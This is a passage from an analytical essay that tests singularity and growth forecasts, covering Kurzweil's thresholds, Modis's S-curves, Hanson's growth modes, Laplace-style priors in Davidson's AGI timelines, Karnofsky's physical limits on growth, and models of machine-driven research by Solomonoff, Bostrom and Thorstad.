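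Kurzweil was right about the extension. But the choice of events could also have produced the past acceleration on the chart, so his more modest use of the chart is doubtful too.

### Growth that matters more at a higher level

In his reply to Kelly in May 2006, Kurzweil first said that his singularity did not involve infinity. He compared it to a black hole, where densities are large but finite and outsiders have great difficulty seeing past the event horizon. He then granted that the curve looks the same at every stage, but argued that later stages can have larger effects. In his example, the internet's growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 looks identical on a logarithmic plot to its growth from 10 million to 80 million ten years later, but the later growth changed far more people's lives.

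This is a much better reply than defending the knee. Kurzweil accepted what the historical argument can establish from the growth record, but denied the additional assumption that equal proportional increases have roughly equal effects. His position doesn't require growth to speed up.

The example alone doesn't make any one doubling special. If each new node is worth about the same to its user, every doubling adds twice as much value as the one before, so the latest is always the most important so far. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarising a talk by Kurzweil, wrote that it is "always the later doublings where the ferocious action is". If this is always true, it was also true in 1985. To show that the coming doubling will be unlike the others, Kurzweil needed to identify a particular level at which the effects of growth change.

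### What a threshold claim has to supply

A French children's riddle is a more exact version of Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads. The lilies double their cover every day and will smother the pond on day 30. The owner decides to cut them back when they cover half of it, and the riddle is to work out which day that will be. The answer is day 29, which leaves one day to save the pond.

| Day | Share of the pond covered | Days left |
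|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 25 | 3% | 5 |
| 28 | 25% | 2 |
| 29 | 50% | 1 |
| 30 | 100% | 0 |

A graph of only the lilies' area has the same shape on day 20 as on day 29. The owner can tell that day 29 is different by knowing the size of the pond, which anyone can measure without looking at the lilies. That size matters because lilies that cover all the water kill whatever lives beneath them.

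Anyone who claims that there is a threshold must name a level that people can establish independently of the growth curve and explain why the effects change there. Otherwise a forecaster can place the threshold wherever the present happens to be, as with the knee.

If the claim does supply them, the forecaster can be quite wrong about the level and still get the date nearly right. A pond twice as large would fill on day 31, and a pond a thousand times as large on day 40. An error by a factor of f moves the date by log2 f doubling times. This is the strength of Kurzweil's way of forecasting, and it also worked for the Human Genome Project. According to the Long Now Foundation, sceptics thought they were being proved right in year 10 of the planned 15, but the project finished on schedule. The genome has a fixed length, so a steady doubling in reading speed gave a predictable finishing date.

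Kurzweil's chessboard analogy is weaker. In 2001 he retold the legend in which the emperor begins to worry after 32 squares, halfway across the board, and remarked that computers had also doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War. The emperor had reason to worry by then because he owed a large field's worth of rice. Nothing similar happens to computers at the 32nd doubling, and its date depends on when the count starts. Kurzweil's own curve for speed per dollar begins in 1900 and completes its 32nd doubling in about 1978.

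The internet passes the test because the world has a known number of people, and a network that reaches most of them differs in kind from one that reaches a few laboratories. A business can close its shops or a government can stop posting forms only when nearly everybody is online. Growing from 80 million users to 8 billion takes fewer than seven doublings, and a few of those were bound to matter far more to most people than the earlier growth from 10,000 nodes.

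But the number of people that made those doublings special also ended them. Likewise, the lilies in the pond stop spreading when they reach the bank. A technological singularity requires a different kind of threshold, one that growth can continue past.

### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's main candidate is the computing power of the human brain. In his reply to Kelly, he said he had estimated it in four ways, all based on working models of particular brain regions. The estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and he used the upper figure. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a higher figure, 10^19, for a simulation that copies every neuron and connection in detail. It multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal.

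These estimates meet the first requirement because they come from neuroscience and would be the same if computers had never improved. They differ by a factor of 100,000, but Kurzweil's curve is so steep that this changes the date when a $1,000 machine reaches them by only about 15 years. On his curve, such a machine reaches 10^14 calculations per second in about 2017, 10^16 in 2023 and 10^19 in about 2032.

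Hardware has fallen behind this schedule. In late 2022 Nvidia launched a $1,599 graphics card that performs about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at standard precision. That is about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, a level that Kurzweil's curve reached around 2016. The gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that many AI programs use. A delay of about seven years would be a minor error in a forecast that covers more than a century.

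The second requirement is more of a problem, because a machine with the brain's computing power doesn't think unless it has the right software. Kurzweil had a separate argument for the software. He estimated that the human genome, once compressed, contains only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the design of the brain must be far simpler than the finished brain. He expected scientists to work out the principles of its several hundred regions "within about twenty years", which was about 2026. They are still far from doing so. The AI systems of the 2020s came mostly from training large networks on text and images, and owed little to brain scans. Kurzweil had said that copying the brain was only one way to get the software, and was partly meant to show that it was possible, so the failure does not refute his conclusion. But his reason for expecting the software to arrive on time was wrong.

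Kurzweil also offered a precedent from human evolution. He argued that only a few small genetic changes, amounting to some tens of thousands of bytes, separate people from their primate ancestors. A larger skull and cortex and a more useful thumb were enough to produce technology, while chimpanzees remain just below the threshold. If he is right, a modest change in a brain once had enormous effects, which is good evidence that such thresholds exist. It is weaker evidence about machines, which already exceed people at some tasks and trail them at others, and may not cross any single threshold.

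The choice of $1,000 also needs a justification. By the formula, a machine with the power of one brain costs $1 million in about 2013, $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. Wages could justify choosing $1,000, because employers would have little use for a million-dollar machine that did an ordinary clerk's job but good reason to buy it for $1,000. That would be a real threshold, but only if the machine could do the job, which can't be inferred from the price of calculations.

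Kurzweil's two best-known dates should therefore be judged differently. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts his repeated predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2029 date could be wrong, but human ability is a level that exists independently of any curve, and employers would have an obvious reason to act differently once machines reached it. The billionfold increase is only a large round number, and he gives no reason why it should matter more than a millionfold increase a few years earlier. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower.

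### Modis and the missing ceilings

The physicist Theodore Modis argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve, and that the knee indicates roughly how much growth is left.

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the difference is 15 per cent, which Modis thought nobody could overlook, so a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13 per cent. He also held that a growth process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about 10 per cent of its final size, and compared it to a tree seedling, which is vulnerable to rabbits until it reaches a tenth of its full height. A trend at its knee already matters but still looks exponential, so it must be between about 10 and 13 per cent of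 its ceiling. *There Will Be No Singularity* concludes that such a trend can grow only by a further factor of seven to ten, or about three doublings. Modis could think of no trend that would become alarming after three more.

The upper limit follows from simple algebra, but the lower limit rests on an analogy, and it fails the test applied to Kurzweil's threshold. Whether a rabbit can eat a seedling depends on the seedling's height in centimetres, not on how tall the tree would have become. Similarly, a computer's usefulness to an accountant depends on the sums it can do, not on how close it is to the physical limits of computing. If the ceiling for computing is a million times higher than the level at which computers begin to transform society, they will begin to transform it at a millionth of their final power. Modis's own example of American oil also falls below his lower limit. He placed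 its knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, and total production had then reached only 7 per cent of its ceiling.

Modis's forecasts of internet use show how hard it is to find a ceiling by fitting curves. He wrote that use in America had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, and that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67 per cent. He predicted that use in the rest of the world would rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. By the early 2020s more than 90 per cent of Americans were online, as were more than 60 per cent of people worldwide, which implies well over half of those outside America and Europe. Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth in Africa, China and India, but only after a lull of about a decade, which did not occur.

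He made a similar mistake about computer chips. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the 2020s. The Intel processor he cited as the newest, from 2012, had about 3 billion. Ten years later Apple was selling one with 114 billion, made by joining two chips.

These failures don't refute the general point that growth in a finite world must stop. Kurzweil accepts this but believes that computing will not level off until after the singularity, and he tried to show it by studying the limits that matter and energy place on computation. That is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on the growth curve. Modis mostly inferred his ceilings from the curves themselves, but Price's logistic curves suggest that a curve gives very little information about its ceiling until growth is close to it. Modis's fit to twentieth-century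 world population flattened within the twenty-first century, while his fit to estimates going back to the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about 2700, with an uncertainty he admitted was very large.

Kurzweil and Modis drew opposite conclusions from the same observation. Kurzweil took the shrinking intervals between major technologies as a sign of acceleration. Modis found that when many small S-curves add up to a large one, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large curve and get shorter as it approaches its ceiling. According to Modis, a labourer loading boxes at a computer factory who noticed that the product names were changing three times as often could infer that the technology was about 87 per cent exhausted. Rapid turnover alone therefore cannot show whether a technology's growth is accelerating or nearing its limit.

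Modis had a stronger argument when he pointed out that the doubling period in Moore's law had lengthened, from one year in 1965 to eighteen months and then, in 1975, to two years. If growth were double exponential, the period should have shortened. Kurzweil could reply that he measured speed per dollar across many kinds of machine, and that any single method slows down before another replaces it.

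### What Kelly conceded in 2026

When Kelly republished his essay in 2026, a reader named Michael commented that the argument worked perfectly for smooth exponentials but missed the point. In a phase transition, such as water turning to steam, the underlying quantity changes smoothly while the system's rules change abruptly. Michael thought the singularity had always been a question about that kind of change, and that redrawing a graph's axes could not settle it.

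In a reply, the writer told him he was right, admitted confusing the intelligence explosion with the phase transition it was supposed to cause, and agreed that "we could have a phase transition any day now". The writer takes responsibility for the essay in the first person, so Kelly almost certainly wrote the reply.

This is a large concession, because Kelly now accepted that the singularity could be real even though an exponential has no special date. His position was now close to Kurzweil's answer of twenty years earlier, that a smooth curve can have abrupt consequences, although he did not adopt Kurzweil's dates.

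Michael did not establish that a transition is coming, either. He wrote only that there were signs that this time was different. Physicists can predict the temperature at which water boils at a given pressure and explain why in terms of its molecules. Henry Adams had used the same comparison with water in 1909, but he had no measure of human thought comparable to temperature and no known value at which a transition would occur.

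## How likely a break in the next doubling is on the historical record, from 2000

Judging by the historical record, the chance of a break in the next doubling is anywhere between about 3 and 50 per cent, depending on what one counts. A forecaster can estimate this chance from how often growth has broken with its own past, even without knowing where a threshold lies. The bolder conclusion of the historical argument is that the next doubling will probably change the world about as much as earlier ones did, but the people who make this claim seldom say how probable they mean.

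### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked for earlier breaks in two million years of world output. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) described the series as three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. He relied mainly on estimates by Brad DeLong, who had inferred early output from early population. Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over so long a span.

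In Hanson's account, growth speeds up when a fast-growing new sector overtakes the old economy. Suppose the old economy produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector produces 1 unit and doubles every 15, and neither doubling time changes. Total output grows by only 9 per cent in the first 75 years, nearly doubles in the next 75, and grows 16-fold in the 75 after that. At year 75 the new sector is only 3 per cent of the economy, and a historian with figures only for the total would have little reason to expect a break.

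Hanson saw a possible example in the scientific journals Price studied. Their number was already doubling every 15 years in about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Output later began doubling about every 15 years too, which he thought was weak evidence that organised science had driven the change. He also pointed out that fast-growing activities almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, so a rapidly doubling sector does not by itself indicate a coming break.

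Simple addition made the change from farming to industry too abrupt, so Hanson preferred a formula with an adjustable sharpness. If x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. Larger values make the change sharper, and values near 0 make it very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. He estimated it at 0.094 for the change to industry, and suggested that better farming had freed workers for industry while industrial technology had improved farming. The table gives the results from Hanson's draft of May 2000.

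| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Doublings of output | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 | about 240 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far | about 145 times |

The six-year doubling time for industry looks odd because output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the economy was then halfway through a long transition from farming, and growth would speed up further. The model's formula implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years from 2000, but it took 19 on the figures Roodman used. DeLong's series makes a larger allowance for new products, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, there is no sign that growth is approaching a doubling every six years.

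Hanson then asked what would happen if the next mode resembled the earlier ones. He included the growth of animal brains before hunting began, which gave him three past jumps in growth rate instead of two. Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Within six years of becoming noticeable, such growth would multiply the economy by more than all the growth since two million BC.

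The date was much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had, the date would be 2072. In the May draft, Hanson wrote that anyone who took the model seriously would find it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

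### What two breaks can support

The weaker wording was wise. Hanson later counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that if the eras were of similar length, the next transition seemed "already overdue".

Two completed eras are too few to show that a break is overdue. If the lengths of all three eras came from the same distribution, the third would be the longest one time in three, so it would not be surprising if it were. Calling a break overdue also assumes that a break becomes more likely as an era goes on. If every doubling has the same chance of a break, a long wait does not make one more likely, just as a long run without a six does not make a six more likely on the next roll of a die.

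The close agreement between the past jumps in speed depends on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7 for his preferred formula. In that version, growth sped up by factors of roughly 150, 270, 15 and 4, and the next doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's estimates also varied between papers. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, he used a theory of investment instead and found that historical trends pointed to fast growth in about a century and a half.

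A small slip in his 2008 article shows how easily such figures shift. He gives the current doubling time as 15 years and the past speed-ups as 60-fold and 250-fold, and concludes that output would soon double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of three weeks to three months. His shorter range is roughly right only with the six-year doubling time from the earlier paper.

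The evidence for the oldest era is also thin. Hanson had just two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, and almost any smooth curve would pass near so few points. The researchers who supplied the estimates wrote only that they could not reject exponential growth.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the changeover to industry in 2060 rather than 2020. He concluded that the timing was less reliable than the growth rates. But the industrial break had already begun by 1900, so he was testing forecasts of how a break would continue, not of when a new one would start. Nobody could have tested a forecast of a new break, because a forecaster in 1700 would have had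 only the change to farming as a precedent.

The cases do support the view that breaks happen and are rare. If Hanson is right about the eras, growth became at least 60 times faster on two occasions, and each change took less time than one doubling of the old economy, so a single doubling can contain a break. There have been two breaks in 26 doublings, or one in 13. In the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argued from this rarity that a plausible feedback loop is not enough to make a break likely. People can think of endless loops that might speed up growth, such as denser cities that produce more inventions, including better ways to build tall buildings, but nearly all of them have failed to change the growth rate of the world economy.

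These breaks are all changes in the speed of growth. A doubling could also be special because steady growth crossed a threshold, and Hanson's data don't measure how often that happens.

### Three ways to count the past

Most versions of the historical argument start later than Hanson, from a run of doublings without any break. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a rule for such cases, which he illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that an event has the same chance, p, of happening in every trial, and that before the trials begin every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n trials without the event, high values of p have become implausible, and the average of the remaining possibilities is

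∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the same answer as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, and then taking the proportion of trials in which the event happened.

To find the chance of at least one event in the next m trials, multiply the chances that each will pass without one. Most of the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of an event is

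m/(n + m + 1)

Suppose technology has doubled ten times, once every 25 years, and none of the doublings brought a break. If each doubling is a trial, the chance of a break in the next one is 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. If each calendar year is a trial, there have been 250 trials and the next doubling contains 25 more, so the chance is 25/276, or 9.1 per cent. The two figures are close because every doubling takes the same number of years.

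A third forecaster might object that research, rather than the passing of time, causes breaks. If the total amount of research ever done also doubles every 25 years, the next doubling will contain as much research as has been done so far. If that amount is N units, the chance of a break is N/(2N + 1), which is almost exactly one half when N is large.

The last column of the table gives the chance that the next nine doublings would all pass without a break, if each method is applied after the first doubling.

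| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next doubling | Chance of a break in the next doubling | Chance of nine more doublings without one, judged after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doubling | 10 | 1 | 8.3% | 18% |
| A calendar year | 250 | 25 | 9.1% | 10% |
| A unit of research | N | N | about 50% | about 0.2% |

Counting units of research would also have given a chance of about one half of a break at each of the nine earlier doublings, and no break came. At those odds, the chance of nine doublings without a break is 1 in 512. The method would still give one half for the tenth, because each new doubling brings as many new trials as there have already been without a break.

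Given these failures, someone who at first trusted the count of doublings and the count of research equally should now favour the count of doublings by about 93 to 1. Averaging the two forecasts with those weights gives 8.8 per cent, barely more than the count of doublings gives alone. Research may still matter, but the failures suggest that a unit of it is less likely to bring a break today than two centuries ago, perhaps because discoveries have become harder, or that the chance per unit was always far lower than Laplace's rule assumes at the start.

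The chance of a break in the next doubling can be well below one half, even though a subtler argument seems to put it there. If research keeps doubling until a break comes, half of all the research before the break will take place in the last doubling, so a researcher picked at random has an even chance of having worked in it. The same pattern appears if a host invites one guest, then two, then four, and so on, rolling a twelve-sided die for each group and ending the party when a 1 comes up. More than half of all the guests will be in the final group whenever the party ends, but each group had only a 1 in 12 chance of being the last, and guests who know which group they are in should use 1 in 12.

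Counting doublings therefore fits this imaginary record best. It also treats all doublings alike, as the historical argument does. But 1 in 12 is well above zero, and over the next ten doublings Laplace's rule gives a 48 per cent chance of at least one break. If s events have happened in n trials, the rule gives a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. For Hanson's two breaks in 26 doublings, that is 3/28, or 11 per cent. The claim that there is no reason to expect a special doubling next thus amounts to odds of roughly ten to one against a break in that doubling, and someone who accepts those odds can still expect a break eventually.

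### Davidson's choice of trials

The most thorough attempt to apply this kind of reasoning is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which estimates the chance that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Many people expect AGI to cause a break in growth, but his estimates cover only its arrival.

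Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the field's first year and 91 per cent in its first ten. Even in 1956, anyone who knew that ambitious projects usually take a long time would have thought those figures absurd. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and using months instead of years raises the chance for the first ten years to 99 per cent.

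His remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial instead of accepting one half. If that chance is 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance of success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the chance of a break in the next 16 years, after 64 years without one, is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. When N is large, 64 years without a break are unsurprising and barely change the forecast.

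To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with other achievements. Eleven major technologies that scientific fields had deliberately pursued took a median of 75 years. Mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. And if history contains only two inventions or developments that transformed work and society as AGI might, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1 in 130. That last comparison is close to the historical argument, because it bases the probability on how rarely such changes have happened, and the result is small but not negligible. Davidson settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and called all the comparisons fairly weak.

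He then defined trials by research instead of years, counting a trial for each 1 per cent increase in the total amount of AI research rather than for each unit of research. Every doubling then contains about 70 trials, however much research it involves. The choice reflects a belief that nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI will need, and that it could be ten times or a thousand times the present total.

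Counting equal units with a low starting chance gives a quite different forecast. Suppose the first unit of research has a one-in-a-million chance of success. After 1,000 failed units, the next doubling has a 0.1 per cent chance. If ten doublings in a row then fail, the one after them has a 34 per cent chance. On those assumptions, later doublings are more likely to bring the break, and the earlier failures are almost no evidence against it. But the forecaster needs some independent reason to choose a million rather than a trillion, just as Kurzweil needed an independent measure of the brain.

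In Davidson's calculation, faster growth raises the chance of AGI by a given date only because more doublings fit into the time. He estimated that AI research was growing by 11 per cent a year, against 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole. The largest amount of computing used to train a single AI system was growing much faster than either. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

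| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total AI research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

After weighting these approaches and allowing a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson put the chance of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent, and at 20 per cent by 2100. Growing at 11 per cent a year, total AI research doubles about two and a half times in 16 years, so his central figure for research is a little over 3 per cent per doubling. This is lower than Laplace's 1 in 12, mainly because Davidson started out more sceptical.

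*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), by Hanson, one of the work's academic reviewers, opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout, so that readers have to search for them. The complaint is partly fair here, since Davidson set the final weights by intuition and the answer changes a good deal with them. Another reviewer disliked the use of a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a one-half probability of heads, although people know far more about the fair one. Davidson's wide range partly answers this objection, but quoting only the 8 per cent omits that information.

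Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the framework as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Critics have doubted that research resembles coin tosses, or that it has a definite first trial. To address the first doubt, Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances in these models came within a factor of two of his own. To address the doubt about the first trial, he moved the starting date back to 5000 BC. When he gave each ancient year less weight because technology advanced so slowly then, the chance by 2036 fell to between 1 and 7 per cent.

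The method deliberately considers only whether AGI has arrived, not how good AI systems are, which is a more serious limitation. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems fell far short of AGI. AI systems have improved greatly since, so the same omission could now make the figures too low. Some trials have also come faster than he allowed for. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more.

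### Karnofsky and the atoms in the galaxy

Laplace and Davidson reasoned from how a series had gone so far, while Davidson's colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, reasoned from the limits on how long it could continue. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about 234 times in 8,200 years, which makes it 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky concluded that growth at the present rate must end within those 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming.

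He also cited an energy calculation that gives an earlier limit. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

Some readers replied that economic value need not track matter. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one, and people might keep finding better ways to arrange the same material for ever. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepted that this was conceivable but tried to show how strange it would be. He supposed, absurdly, that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagined a whole year of such seconds, and supposed that every atom in the galaxy was a person living that year. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would pass this total in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's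 year would have to be 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky put ten times too many seconds in a year, but the mistake moves his date by only about 115 years. Even a huge error about how much value an atom can support would change the date fairly little, since growth would reach a ceiling a trillion times higher after another 1,400 years. The argument would fail only if value had no ceiling, which Karnofsky admitted he had not proved impossible. He asked why anyone should expect a trend that is a couple of centuries old to last for another ten thousand years. He also assumed that growth of 2 per cent means 2 per cent more of whatever is really valuable. Someone who thinks official growth figures measure something less than that could accept that they might rise for longer.

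Karnofsky concludes that this is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, because present growth can last at most about 82 more centuries. That is remarkable, given that humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries.

The limit applies equally to every doubling, so it does not make the next one remarkable. A century of 2 per cent growth contains about three doublings. By the same calculation, someone in 1950 had about 236 doublings left, and someone in 2100 will have about 232. If we knew only that growth must end somewhere in the next 234 doublings, and each were equally likely to be the last, the chance that the next one is the last would be 0.4 per cent, far lower than Laplace's rule gives.

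Growth could end much sooner, and Karnofsky thinks it may. He describes three possibilities: stagnation, a collapse, and an explosion of even faster growth. Stagnation would resemble the saturation that Price forecast for science. An explosion would use up the remaining doublings in less than 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and in about nine years if it doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's forecast. Karnofsky takes an explosion seriously because of Roodman's long acceleration and the prospect of machines that could do the work of human minds. We can't estimate when it might begin from the number of atoms in the galaxy.

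## Whether machine researchers would shorten the doubling time, 2014 to 2026

The best reply to the historical argument is that people did the research behind every recorded doubling, but machines may do it for the next. This reply challenges only the premise that the next doubling will have the same causes as the earlier ones.

I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965 was an early version of the idea. As the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good only implied that each new machine would design a better one. He also didn't say how fast the machines would improve. Progress might speed up, or it might slow down if each improvement took longer to find than the last.

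### Solomonoff's model

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modeled how quickly machine researchers could speed up computers. In the simple version that Ord retells, machines take over the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The machine researchers then run on the faster computers, so they need only one year for the second doubling and half a year for the third. The model's computers therefore become infinitely fast after 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4 years.

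The original model, which Solomonoff (1985) set out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is slower and includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that x doubles every four years while c stays at 1. Once machines have doubled the community, x doubles every two years.

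If R is 1, the first year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community, even at the starting price, and both quantities become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending, this takes 11.11 years. With a hundredth, it takes 21.51 years, only about 17 years longer than with full spending.

Solomonoff wrote that when equations give an infinite result, they have usually stopped being valid, and he forecast only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. His second equation also makes the large assumption that a community of a given size always takes the same time to double computing power, however many doublings have come before. He admitted that, for technologies nobody had yet invented, this was "a faith based on performance of the past".

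### Bostrom's constant effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar assumption in *Superintelligence* (2014). He took the rate at which a system's intelligence grows to be the design effort put into it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. If roughly constant human effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, he argued, then the same effort adds twice as much capacity in each 18-month period as in the one before, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity.

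Now suppose that the system starts to work on its own design, and that its effort is proportional to its capacity. Greater capacity then both adds effort and lowers recalcitrance, and growth becomes hyperbolic. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, capacity doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit the equation

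dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) · (1 + I) · I

where I is capacity, which starts at 1, and t is in months. The 1 in the brackets represents the human designers, who would need 18 months to double the system once by themselves. With the system's help, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 18 months.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that Bostrom misread the history. The 18-month doubling came roughly from Moore's law and better software, and the effort behind Moore's law grew greatly, because companies had to spend much more money and employ many more researchers to sustain the doublings. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

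Research has become less productive in other fields too. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first.

### What kept the doubling time constant

Bloom and colleagues' estimate undermines both Bostrom's argument and the historical argument. Between 1971 and 2014 transistor counts doubled about 21 times, once every two years, while the research needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. The doubling time stayed at two years because research effort rose about as fast as the difficulty. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have doubled only ten or eleven times by 2014.

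*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the general rule for steady growth:

growth rate of technology = λ · (growth rate of the number of researchers) / β

Here λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and less if they duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. If the number of researchers stops growing, the formula gives a steady growth rate of zero, so a constant doubling time requires the number of researchers to keep growing.

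Research effort across the whole economy grew by about 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015. Growth in the number of human researchers cannot sustain that rate indefinitely because, as Price pointed out, there would eventually be two scientists for every person. So we shouldn't expect the old doubling time to last, even without AI.

The next table shows three possible futures for chips, starting from a doubling that took two years. All three rest on the assumptions that each doubling needs 14 per cent more research than the last and that twice the effort halves the time.

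| What happens to research effort | Next doubling | The one after | The third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rises by 14% with each doubling, as before | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 20 years |
| It stays at its present level | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.0 years | 45 years |
| It doubles whenever chips double | 1.1 years | 0.65 years | 0.37 years | 2.7 years |

The last row adds Bloom and colleagues' growing difficulty to Solomonoff's model, which still reaches infinity in less than three years. The row assumes that chip research needs only thinking, and that chips twice as powerful do twice as much of it, so it is not a forecast. But it shows that a constant doubling time in the past is compatible with all three futures.

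### How strong Thorstad's objections are

Thorstad is right that the effect of even slowly diminishing returns would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement, but research effort can compound too. After ten more doublings, the next one would need nearly four times as much research as a doubling needs now, while in the last row of the table 1,024 times as much effort would be available. He is also right that machines would face the same growing difficulty as human researchers, because it comes from the problem itself. The doubling time would still shorten if research capacity grew faster than the difficulty.

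His objections to the assumptions behind the last row are stronger. One is that better hardware does not bring equally large gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

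But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths on this measure gives the odds that one will beat the other. A chess program that gains the same number of Elo points each year improves exponentially on that measure. Neither scale measures skill at research. The last row of the table also requires only more researchers, not cleverer ones, and twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of a program.

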